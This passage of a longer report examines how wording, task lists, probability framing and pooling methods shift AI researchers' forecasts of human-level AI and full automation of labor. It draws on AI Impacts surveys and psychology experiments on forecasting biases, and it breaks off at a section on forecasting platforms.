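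The effect of a list depends on how people read it. If they read it as a series of achievements that lead to one another, the Istanbul result suggests they will give earlier dates. A list that names only translation, coding and office work might also lead to earlier dates by drawing attention away from harder tasks. Unpacking can also shift dates by changing what people think the milestone includes, rather than its support. For example, someone who had taken "every task" to mean office work may start counting home repair when a list mentions it.

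### Listing the steps of a task

Timeline surveys often ask for a date rather than a probability, so experiments on planning are a closer match. People usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which is called the planning fallacy. In 2004, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people to estimate the time for tasks such as holiday shopping, getting ready for a date and formatting a document. Some of them first broke the task into parts. Those who did gave longer estimates and showed a smaller planning fallacy, according to Moher's summary in a thesis on the same effect. Kruger and Evans also found a larger effect for tasks with more parts, which suggests that estimates for "every task" milestones should be especially sensitive to unpacking.

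The time for a task is roughly the sum of its steps, so every step a person forgets makes the estimate too short. But a conjunctive milestone is reached when its last component is achieved. A forecaster who already has robot surgeons in mind has no reason to change the date after seeing novels on a list of components, unless they think novels might take even longer. Unpacking the milestone should therefore most affect the estimates of people who overlooked the slow components.

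The planning result does not always hold. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, randomly assigned online workers to one of two surveys and found that unpacking a to-do list did not significantly reduce the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, the kind people attribute to chance, such as traffic on the way to a shop. Uncertainty is epistemic when people see the answer as fixed but don't know it. Someone who sees the difficulty of building a good robot hand as an unknown fact might therefore change their estimate less when given a list.

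### How the answer options pull probabilities

How a question divides the possibilities also affects the answers. In a 2003 study, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the next week. This wording suggests two cases, Sunday being hottest or not, and an even split gives 50%. Others judged how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. This wording suggests seven cases, and an even split gives about 14%. Each group's answers leaned toward the even split for its wording.

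Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this partition dependence. They think that people start by giving every listed option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found the bias for separate events and for continuous quantities. A date is a continuous quantity. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model judgments of this type as a weighted mix of a person's support for an event and an equal split. In simplified form:

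judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (share of options)

The weight w measures how much an equal split across the options influences the answer. Suppose a respondent believes there is a 60% chance of the milestone by 2050, and w is 0.3. If a survey offers three periods before 2050 and one after it, an equal split puts 75% before 2050, and the respondent reports 64.5%. If it offers one period before 2050 and three after, an equal split puts 25% before 2050, and the same person reports 49.5%, which moves the implied median from before 2050 to after it.

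Recent evidence suggests that partition dependence is real but weaker than the early studies implied. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, reports that most scenarios showed it. Ding and Feldman repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans and estimated eleven effects. Seven went in the original direction but were smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero.

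### When breaking up the question adds error

If packed questions produce dates that are too early, asking about each component and combining the answers might help, depending on how the errors combine. When someone adds up the times for ten equally long steps, and each estimate is typically off by 20% in a random direction, many of the errors cancel and the total is typically off by only about 6%. But errors that all go the same way compound when probabilities are multiplied. If each of ten probabilities is 10% too low, their product is about 65% too low.

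The multiple-stage fallacy, Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying the probabilities of stages, describes errors of this kind. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of passing each of six stages to the nomination. Once Trump had passed four, this implied only a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at about 75%.

Another objection is that people avoid extreme probabilities. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, the market price implied something like an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Someone who has read about overconfidence may hesitate to assign such high probabilities to several stages in a row. Partition dependence would make this worse, since every yes-or-no question pulls the answer toward 50%. If a forecaster believes each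 of ten components has a 95% chance of arriving by 2050, given that the earlier ones have arrived, the chance of all ten is 60%. With w, the weight on 50%, set at 0.2, the forecaster reports 86% for each component, and the product falls to 22%. The median moves from before 2050 to well after it, even though the forecaster has accounted for the dependence between components.

Yudkowsky also points out that a stage on the list may not be necessary, because there may be another way to reach the outcome. This applies more to forecasts of how AI will develop than to the definition of a conjunctive milestone. If the definition includes home repair, AI must be able to do home repair to reach the milestone. But a forecaster who replaces "home repair" with "humanoid robots with good hands" treats one way of meeting that requirement as the only way, and the forecast date will be too late if a different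 machine does the job first.

Multiplying the component probabilities therefore tends to produce the opposite error from the one Bar-Hillel's subjects made. If both errors affect the same forecaster, the date their beliefs imply lies somewhere between their answer to the packed question and the date a researcher would calculate from their answers about components. Part of the difference between those two dates then comes from how the questions were asked rather than from the definition itself.

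### From students to AI researchers

Expertise helps people avoid this error somewhat, but not much when the error is hard to see. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists lists of symptoms in which one item combined an unlikely symptom with a typical one. When the same list also included the unlikely symptom alone, the internists ranked the combination as more probable than that symptom 91% of the time. Doctoral students in decision science did no better than untrained undergraduates when the two critical statements about Linda were among eight on a list. On a simpler version that made the comparison obvious, 36% of graduate students with statistics training made the error, a much lower rate than among undergraduates.

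Timeline surveys resemble the harder version because respondents who see only one definition have nothing to compare it with. They also answer alone and usually have no money at stake. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) found that modest payments made the conjunction fallacy less common and that letting people consult each other reduced it much further. Forecasters who argue over their estimates for weeks should be less prone to such errors than someone filling in a twelve-minute questionnaire.

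Fox and Clemen found that partition dependence was weaker when people knew more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. AI researchers know a great deal about current systems, but not necessarily about when a machine will be able to do every job, and none of them has practiced forecasting such an event and learning the result.

These experiments do not show how many years a list of components would add to a date decades away, because a person can check an estimate for formatting a document within the hour, and the diplomatic forecasts looked only a year ahead. It is more reasonable to guess that a list would make dates later, and the later dates that AI researchers give for FAOL than for HLMI may be an example. But the direction depends on whether the list reminds people of what machines still can't do or gives them a convincing story about how machines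 will learn to do it.

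## Survey experiments that varied the wording

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers two versions of one question. Some respondents estimated when machines will be able to do every task (HLMI), and others estimated when they will be able to do every occupation (FAOL). In 2023, the pooled date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar beliefs about AI, and the 69-year gap must come almost entirely from the questions.

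### How the surveys worked

In 2016, 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted took part. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,778, with response rates of 17% and 15%. The first two surveys went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. Grace and colleagues report that authors who had published only at the new venues differed from the rest by less than a year on HLMI and by about six years on FAOL. Low response rates make it less certain that the results represent the whole field. They matter less for the comparison between HLMI and FAOL, because participants were randomly assigned after they had agreed to take part.

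Respondents had to work quickly. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) estimated in its introduction that the questions would take about 15 minutes and asked for "current best guesses".

The HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and then dated HLMI directly.

The FAOL group answered questions about individual occupations before estimating when "all occupations are fully automatable". They first read what makes a single occupation fully automatable, and estimated when this would be true of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen.

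The software also split respondents evenly between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings, and each person kept the same framing throughout. The analysts discarded answers in which the probability fell over time. In 2023, they recorded "never" as 100 million years. They then averaged the fitted curves from both framings.

| Survey | HLMI respondents | HLMI, 10% date | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL respondents | FAOL, 10% date | FAOL, 50% date | Gap between 50% dates |
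|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 97 | 2036 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 202 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 774 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 counts include answers that the analysts later discarded. Grace and colleagues also give 2138 in one place as the 2016 survey's date for FAOL, which matches the 122 years they reported at the time.

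The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the 2023 date for FAOL, 93 years ahead, depends partly on how the fitted curves extend beyond the answers. Respondents in the fixed-years framing gave probabilities for at most 50 years ahead. The raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulates, also show a large gap. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answer in 2023 for when the chance would reach 50% was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

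### Why the gap is puzzling

A machine that can do every task can do all the tasks in any job, such as a surgeon's. HLMI therefore seems to imply FAOL, so a consistent respondent could not give FAOL a later date than HLMI. Read literally, FAOL is slightly easier to achieve, since it requires only that someone could build the machines.

The HLMI definition includes every task, even work that might seem to make an occupation more than the sum of its tasks. A manager, for example, has to decide what to do next and deal with the consequences, and these are tasks too. Grace and colleagues conclude that reaching HLMI would mean that FAOL had already arrived or was close.

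The conflict appears even in forecasts for single occupations. In 2023, the pooled dates for surgeon and AI researcher were both later than the date for HLMI, although each job is only a small part of "every task". The 2016 results show the same conflict for AI research. Grace and colleagues reported that respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates put HLMI 30 years away and the automation of AI research 109 years away, while those who had studied in North America put them 74 and 124 years away.

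The Asian group also put FAOL 104 years away, five years before the automation of AI research, even though FAOL requires that automation. The survey had only 97 FAOL responses across all regions, so the five-year gap could easily be noise.

The surveys also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues projected each person's rate of progress forward, and in 2023 the median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because a conjunctive milestone isn't met until the slowest area reaches human level, and the median describes an area in the middle.

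### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. They point out that the questions differ in more than the words "task" and "occupation".

The FAOL group had just thought about five jobs, including one they had picked for being hard to automate. This could have reminded them of the jobs that would take longest to automate, as in the unpacking experiments. Someone who has just predicted that the last occupation will be automated in 80 years can hardly predict full automation in 25. The HLMI group had no equivalent prompt, at least in 2016, when the questions about single tasks came later in the questionnaire.

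Changes between surveys fit this explanation. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing moved their date for the last occupation about 32 years earlier and their date for FAOL about 38 years earlier, while the date for truck drivers hardly changed. People may therefore have answered the FAOL question by thinking of the hardest job. But the 32-year estimate is imprecise (its confidence interval is 5 to 59 years), and thinking of the hardest job is the correct way to date a conjunctive milestone. If the list of occupations caused the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, the HLMI date may be too early because respondents overlooked the hardest tasks.

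The series of questions might also have pushed dates later because people who answer several similar questions in a row may feel, without good reason, that each answer should be later than the one before. The 2016 respondents did not do this throughout if they saw the questions in the order in which Grace and colleagues list them. In that order, retail salesperson follows surgeon, but respondents expected machines to be able to work in retail by 2031 and as surgeons by 2053. The tendency could still matter at the last step, where people may add some years to their date for the last occupation simply because "all occupations" sounds harder. The anonymized answers are public, so analysts could check how many years each respondent added.

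The instruction to assume no major disruption probably explains little of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Only the HLMI group read it, so the FAOL group could allow for wars, disasters or anything else that might stop research. The pooled chance by around 2050 is a little over 50% for HLMI and about 20% for FAOL. If disruption alone caused that difference, the FAOL group would have to believe there is roughly a 60% chance of a disruption severe enough to keep machines from reaching the milestone by then. Nobody asked them to estimate this chance, but that would be a very pessimistic view, and many people probably assume that research will continue even without the instruction.

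Respondents may also have taken "task" to mean something short and well specified, like an item on a benchmark, and "occupation" to mean years of varied responsibilities. If so, the two groups had different components in mind, and the gap between their answers is definitional in the strict sense.

The jobs that respondents named as among the last to become automatable give little support to the idea that some of them might have counted physical work only as part of occupations. In 2023, the most common category was computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and the arts, media and sports (39). Healthcare includes a lot of manual work, but construction and repair are not among the top five. The late date for AI researchers, who work mostly at computers, also suggests that robotics is not the main reason.

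"Full automation of labor" also sounds like an economic change, so some respondents may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment. When they discuss the gap, they also describe HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's older words, as machines that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical human. The gap is no longer puzzling under these descriptions, because they make HLMI much easier to achieve and add a requirement to FAOL.

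The review shows how easily a definition can change between a survey and its readers. It is weaker evidence about the respondents, partly because language models drafted most of its text, which the human authors then checked. The 2016 respondents also expected truck driving to be automatable within 11 years, which does not suggest that they were including the time the whole industry would take to adopt the technology.

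None of the three surveys can separate these explanations, because the list of jobs, the missing instruction and the word "occupation" always appeared together. The list and a narrow reading of "task" seem the most plausible, and both could have affected the answers. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 its *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon".

### Asking for a year or for a probability

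The choice of framing also changes the dates, even though the milestone is the same. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, respondents in the fixed-years framing put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while those in the fixed-probabilities framing put it 17 years away. Random assignment again rules out different beliefs as the main cause of the gap.

Respondents predicted HLMI sooner when asked for a year than when asked for a probability. Those asked for the year with a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median answer of 20 years away, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median answer of 30%. Adamczewski finds the same pattern for individual jobs. Respondents asked for a probability gave a median 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, but about 85% of those asked for the year with a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier.

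The effect had already appeared in the 2016 answers, where a regression by Grace and colleagues implies that the fixed-probabilities framing shortened the predicted wait for HLMI by about 29%. They found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, so they averaged the two. The 2047 date therefore combines quite different answers from two groups to the same question.

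The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in both framings, so the framing can't explain it. The fixed-years questions did differ slightly, however, as the longest period was 40 years for HLMI and 50 for FAOL. This difference began as a mistake in 2016, and the researchers kept it so that the surveys would stay comparable.

Zhang and colleagues found an even larger framing effect in their 2019 survey. They used regressions to predict the year by which each respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance. In the model with only demographic variables, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected a 49% shorter wait than those who had studied in North America. Once the model also included features of the survey, question framing was the only significant predictor, with the fixed-probabilities framing making the expected wait 57% shorter.

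Framing can be a statistically significant predictor and still leave most of the differences between respondents unexplained. All the respondents in these regressions had the same definition, so the regressions can't show whether definitions matter.

Zhang and colleagues' definition is looser than the 2016 survey's because it allows some tasks to be missing and has no price condition, so it should give an earlier date. But when they pooled both sets of answers in the same way, they got 2060 for their definition and 2058 for the 2016 one. This comparison is only a rough test of the effect of wording.

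Respondents may have paid little attention to the exact threshold. Or researchers may have become more pessimistic between 2016 and 2019, which would have canceled out the effect of the easier definition. Zhang and colleagues could match 49 people from the 2016 survey to their answers to the original question. The pooled date for this group moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change was not statistically significant. Because nobody assigned the two definitions at random, the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

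### How pooling affects the dates

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers to see how much the results depend on the analysts' choices. He made three changes that affect the numbers, replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of a respondent's points, taking the median of the curves instead of the mean, and combining the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight.

| Answers and method | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
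|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His calculation with the original method puts FAOL at 2110, six years earlier than the published date.

The type of curve made little difference to the pooled dates because most of the individual fits were acceptable. A few were poor, such as that for a respondent who gave a 90% chance for 150 years ahead, where the gamma curve gave 99.98%.

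Taking the median matters much more for the later dates. Suppose six out of ten respondents are sure FAOL will arrive by 2080, and the other four are sure it will arrive in 2800. The mean probability reaches 60% in 2080 and stays there until 2800, which is therefore the 80% date. The median reaches 100% in 2080. The real answers are less extreme, but the fitted probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 form one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, which is why the mean gives an 80% date of 2843. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one pools years or probabilities. Averaging the raw years would not give a useful date. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers or said "never".

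These choices do not remove the gap between HLMI and FAOL. When Adamczewski analyzed the two sets of answers separately, his method produced median years very similar to the published ones.

Adamczewski argues for combining the HLMI and FAOL forecasts because of how people use the results. He looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both, and the other 13 gave neither. A single figure would keep readers from picking whichever date suits them. Combining the forecasts makes sense if HLMI and FAOL are two descriptions of the same event, as he argues. But if respondents pictured different events, the combined date of 2073 is not a forecast of either one, and it hides the difference between the two forecasts, which is the best evidence that the wording matters.

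### Disagreement among people who answered the same question

The gap between HLMI and FAOL shows that changing the question alone can move the average forecast by decades, so two surveys with different wordings can produce very different dates even if their respondents agree about AI. But the raw answers from 2023 show that people also disagreed widely when they answered the same question in the same framing.

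| Answer | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance, 15th percentile | 7 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance, median | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 50% chance, 85th percentile | 50 | 200 |
| Chance within 20 years, 15th percentile | 4% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years, median | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 20 years, 85th percentile | 75% | 30% |

Asking about FAOL instead of HLMI makes the median wait 3.5 times as long. The wait at the 85th percentile is about 7 times as long as at the 15th within the HLMI group, and 10 times as long within the FAOL group. Even if everyone had answered the HLMI question, forecasts would have differed by decades.

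This remaining spread is not necessarily all disagreement about AI capabilities. Two people who read "every task" can still picture different tasks, just as the two groups may have pictured different things when they read "task" and "occupation". The 44-year gap between Asian and North American respondents' HLMI forecasts in 2016 could likewise reflect different expectations about AI, different readings of the definition, or both.

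Respondents do not seem to realize how much their forecasts differ. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

The published comparison also doesn't show how far one person's dates would move. A researcher who saw both questions might give dates 70 years apart, or might notice the conflict and change one of them. Moving the HLMI date later would suggest that the person had overlooked some tasks, while moving the FAOL date earlier would suggest that the list of occupations had made automation seem too difficult.

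## Forecasts for single tasks compared with forecasts for the whole

A conjunctive milestone can't arrive before its slowest component, so someone who expects machines to prove publishable theorems in 2045 can't consistently expect them to do every task by 2040. Several surveys have collected forecasts for both single tasks and the whole set, so readers can check whether the two are consistent. The forecasts date from 2009, 2018 and 2023, and AI systems have since done many of the tasks.

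### Tasks and occupations in the 2023 survey

Besides forecasting HLMI or FAOL, respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey each estimated when four tasks from a list of 39 would become feasible for AI. Each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible once a top lab with ample resources could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. Grace and colleagues pooled the answers as they did for HLMI, and the pooled forecasts gave 33 of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. These included folding laundry as fast as a clothing store employee, writing a bestselling novel and matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition.

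In an earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues list the waits for the six slowest tasks, shown here with the two wholes.

| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a machine learning study | 12 | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write the paper | 19 | 2042 |
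| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 | 2045 |
| **HLMI (every task)** | 24 | 2047 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 | 2050 |
| **FAOL (every occupation)** | 93 | 2116 |

Of the four occupations, respondents expected retail salesperson to become automatable first, followed by truck driver, at about 12 years. They put surgeon and AI researcher later than the unsolved mathematical problem, and so later than HLMI.

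For AI research, respondents expected AI to be able to fine-tune a language model by 2028, replicate a published study by 2035 and produce a new one by 2042, but to do the whole job of an AI researcher only after 2050. The later date for the job makes sense, because the job includes all three tasks and more. The date for HLMI is inconsistent with the date for the job, since "every task" includes everything an AI researcher does.

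Averaging alone can't create such a conflict. If every respondent thought HLMI by a given year was no more likely than the automation of AI research by that year, the average probability for HLMI couldn't be higher either. Different people answered the two questions, but the survey assigned people to questions at random. So unless sampling error and the fitted curves explain the conflict, some respondents must have read the questions differently or held inconsistent beliefs.

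The mathematical problem is weaker evidence of inconsistency. A machine could be better than every living mathematician and still not have solved a problem that none of them has been able to solve. The gap from HLMI is also only three years, which could be due to chance with about 250 answers.

The HLMI forecast is suspiciously early even without that problem. Its median is only two years after the median for proving publishable theorems, although the median for completing a whole set of tasks is usually later than the latest median for any single task in the set. Two years is very little time for AI to master the thousands of unlisted tasks, unless it can do nearly all of them by the time it can prove such theorems.

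The tasks also had easier thresholds than HLMI. A laundry robot only had to match the median store employee, at any price, while HLMI requires machines to beat human workers and cost less. Respondents should expect the same tasks to meet HLMI's thresholds even later, which makes the 2047 forecast for HLMI harder to reconcile with their other answers.

### Why nobody can add up the parts

These comparisons use group averages. Each respondent dated only four tasks, so nobody can calculate what date a particular respondent's beliefs imply for the whole. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave participants randomized subsets of the questions. If every task was equally likely to be assigned, only about one person in ten saw the unsolved mathematical problem, and about half saw none of the six slowest tasks.

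It is also hard to tell which tasks people expected to arrive together, and the date for the whole depends heavily on this. Only about 20 people would have seen any given pair of tasks, half of them in each framing.

A person can't consistently give HLMI an earlier date than the latest of their dates for the four tasks. Well over 100 people probably dated both HLMI and the unsolved mathematical problem. Analysts could use the public data to count how many of them gave HLMI the earlier date, and do the same for theorems and house wiring. These counts would show whether individuals contradict themselves, which the pooled dates can't show.

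Even complete answers for all 39 tasks would not give a date for "every task". Eight involve games such as poker, Go and StarCraft, while only four require a robot body. None involves caring for a patient, teaching a class or managing staff. If one of the missing tasks is the slowest, the list can only give an earliest possible date for the whole.

### Parts and wholes moved differently between surveys

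If respondents based their forecasts for HLMI and FAOL on their forecasts for single tasks, the two kinds of forecast should move together. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. But forecasts for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later.

The contrast is smaller when each change is measured as a proportion of the wait. The wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. The same proportional fall for a task that was eight years away in 2022 would have moved its date from 2030 to 2028. The tasks' dates moved about half as far.

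The slowest components matter most, and their forecast dates did not all change. Among respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing, the date for publishable theorems hardly changed, with a confidence interval of about seven years in either direction. The date for surgeon moved about 6 years earlier, and the date for AI researcher about 22 years earlier. Respondents seem to have revised their forecasts for whole jobs much more than for the tasks on the list.

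Over longer periods, forecasts for single tasks and for HLMI have moved in opposite directions. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in the 2023 survey, while the date for HLMI was 14 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse in 2019. Their respondents expected several near-term milestones sooner than respondents had in 2016, but the small group who answered both surveys put HLMI later. That change was not statistically significant.

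One possible explanation is that respondents base their forecasts for the whole on a general impression of how fast AI is advancing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which could have changed that impression without making anyone reconsider their forecasts for theorem-proving. Respondents may also have changed their minds about tasks that the survey left out.

### Extrapolating from progress so far

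Grace and colleagues' projection of 19 years to human-level performance did not come from asking for forecasts. Respondents named the area of AI they had worked in longest and how long they had worked there. They then estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues assumed that progress would continue at the same rate:

total time = years worked / share of the distance covered

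A researcher who has seen 20% of the distance covered in five years would expect the remaining 80% to take 20 years.

The 19-year estimate is probably too long for these areas, because 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said the first half. The formula also counts from when a respondent entered the field, and the paper does not mention subtracting the years already worked. If nobody subtracted them, the remaining wait would be even shorter.

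It is less clear what the projections imply for "every task". Some respondents named an ability, such as speech recognition, and others a method, such as reinforcement learning. Grace and colleagues point out that a few successful methods might be enough to automate everything, even if the others never reach human level. The projections also leave out abilities that no respondent works on. They are therefore a rough check on whether researchers' views of their own fields match their forecasts for AI in general, and they fit HLMI (24 years) much better than FAOL (93 years).

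### Do people agree more about single tasks?

If definitions caused most of the disagreement about wholes, people should agree much more about a narrow, clearly described component. Grace and colleagues' chart of the 39 tasks can't test this because its ranges come from averaged curves, which combine each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. Adamczewski gives the raw answers for one occupation, retail salesperson, which can be compared with the raw answers for the two wholes.

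| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance, 85th percentile | Chance within 20 years, 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 10% | 50% | 98% |
| HLMI | 50 | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| FAOL | 200 | 0% | 2% | 30% |

Measured in years, people disagreed far less about retail than about HLMI or FAOL. The middle 70% of answers for retail must span less than 20 years, compared with 43 for HLMI (7 to 50) and 180 for FAOL (20 to 200). Measured as a ratio, the difference may be small or absent. The 85th percentile for HLMI is about seven times the 15th, and retail would have the same ratio if its 15th percentile were just under three years.

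The order is reversed for probabilities. The middle 70% of answers about 20 years ahead span 88 percentage points for retail, 71 for HLMI and 30 for FAOL. Most people thought FAOL very unlikely within 20 years, so their answers were bunched near zero. For retail, optimists were almost certain that 20 years was enough, while pessimists doubted it. Breaking the milestone into parts may therefore narrow the range of dates without showing that people agree more about AI.

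Respondents could picture retail work in different ways because it is still a whole job. A mathematical proof leaves less to interpret. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. One quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. They may have disagreed about how much human help to allow, but differences in definition can hardly explain most of that gap.

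### From 90% of tasks to 99%

In 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences, and 164 completed the questionnaire. The researchers defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do. Each respondent estimated when AI systems could together do 50%, 90% and 99% of these tasks at least as well as a typical human, and when a single system could do 90% and 99% of them. Their paper, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, gives the median time until respondents expected a 50% chance of reaching these milestones, along with the number of people whose answers amounted to "never".

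| Share of human tasks | Many systems together, years | "Never" | A single system, years | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | Not asked | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 | 6 | 32.5 | 8 |
| 99% | 50 | 15 | 50 | 15 |

For many systems together, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% moves the median forecast from 2043 to 2068, doubling the wait. For a single system, the same change adds 17.5 years. Requiring one system to do everything has a smaller effect, adding 7.5 years at the 90% threshold and none at 99%.

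The same people answered every question, so differences between groups of respondents can't explain these shifts. But the questions ran in order from 50% to 99%, and people may have felt that each answer should be clearly later than the one before. Many may also have chosen 50 years because it is a round number. The analysis left out the "never" answers, which were more common at 99%, so the true shift is probably somewhat larger.

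A similar change had little effect, however, when separate groups saw the two definitions. Zhang and colleagues asked about more than 90% of tasks and got almost the same pooled date as the 2016 survey, which asked about every task. Perhaps people take little notice of a threshold until they see it change. If so, either surveys that show everyone a single definition understate how much the share of tasks matters to respondents, or surveys that show several definitions exaggerate it.

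The 2018 respondents expected the last tasks to be hard. Their median estimates were that AI could already do 21.5% of human tasks and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. If progress continued at the four points a year they expected between years five and ten, AI would reach 90% in under 18 years and 99% in about 20, but their median forecasts for those levels were 25 and 50 years.

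Respondents also disagreed about the share of tasks that AI could already do, with estimates ranging from almost none to almost all. Beliefs about future progress can't explain that range, so respondents must have counted tasks differently, meant different things by "feasible", or known different things about existing systems. Respondents with different estimates of today's share will probably also give different dates for 90%, and if we saw only the dates, they would seem to disagree about the pace of AI.

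Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee also compared the conferences, and their regressions imply that people at a conference on human-level AI expected waits about half as long as the other respondents did, for both the 90% and the 99% thresholds. Halving the wait makes a gap of about 12 years if the longer wait is 25 years, and 25 years if it is 50. Mia and Karl's dates likewise moved further apart as the milestone became harder, although the ratio between their waits stayed the same.

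In this survey, changing the threshold from 90% to 99% made about as much difference to the dates as which conference the respondents had attended. Neither accounted for most of the spread. Conference, job, region and gender together explained at most 16% of the variation in dates for any one threshold.

### Which component comes last

People can also disagree about the order in which components will arrive. At a 2009 conference on AGI, 21 attendees estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as a third grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human level. The median date for a 50% chance of passing the Turing test was 2040, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports strong disagreement about both the timing and the order of the milestones.

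The attendees agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a magazine summary by Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), gives their reasons for ordering the rest differently. One expert thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passes as human has to hide its superior abilities. Another thought the test required the same intelligence as the science, plus the ability to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third expert thought advances in language processing might let AI pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third grader.

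The third expert's remark is about what the component means. If "as intelligent as a third grader" means passing the exam, it might come first, but if it means understanding the world as a child does, it could come much later. Defining a milestone by named components can therefore leave the same ambiguity in each component.

When experts disagree about which ability will come first, changing a milestone's definition can also change one expert's forecast but not another's. Suppose one expert expects AI to produce Nobel-quality science in 2030 and pass the Turing test in 2040, and another expects the reverse. Both would forecast 2040 for a milestone that requires both abilities. If the definition drops the Turing test, the first expert's forecast moves to 2030 and the second's stays at 2040.

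The 2023 respondents also disagreed about which occupations would be among the last to become automatable, with answers ranging from computing and the sciences to healthcare. So although "all occupations" has the same definition for everyone, one person is in effect forecasting when mathematicians' work can be automated, and another when surgeons' work can.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later helped fund the 2023 survey, pointed out in 2016 that by the time machines can do the last occupation, whichever it is, they will probably be far better than people at most of the others. The date for a conjunctive milestone is thus a poor guide to when AI will match people at most things. In the 2023 survey, the pooled forecast for FAOL was 2116, but respondents expected 33 of the 39 tasks to be feasible by 2033.

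## Multi-part definitions on forecasting platforms and expert panels

No survey could list everything that "every task" includes. A forecasting platform has to be more specific because someone will have to judge whether the event happened. Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, defines AGI by a short list of tests. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, also has a written definition of AGI but relies on a vote of its panelists to judge whether it has been met.

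### Two lists of four conditions

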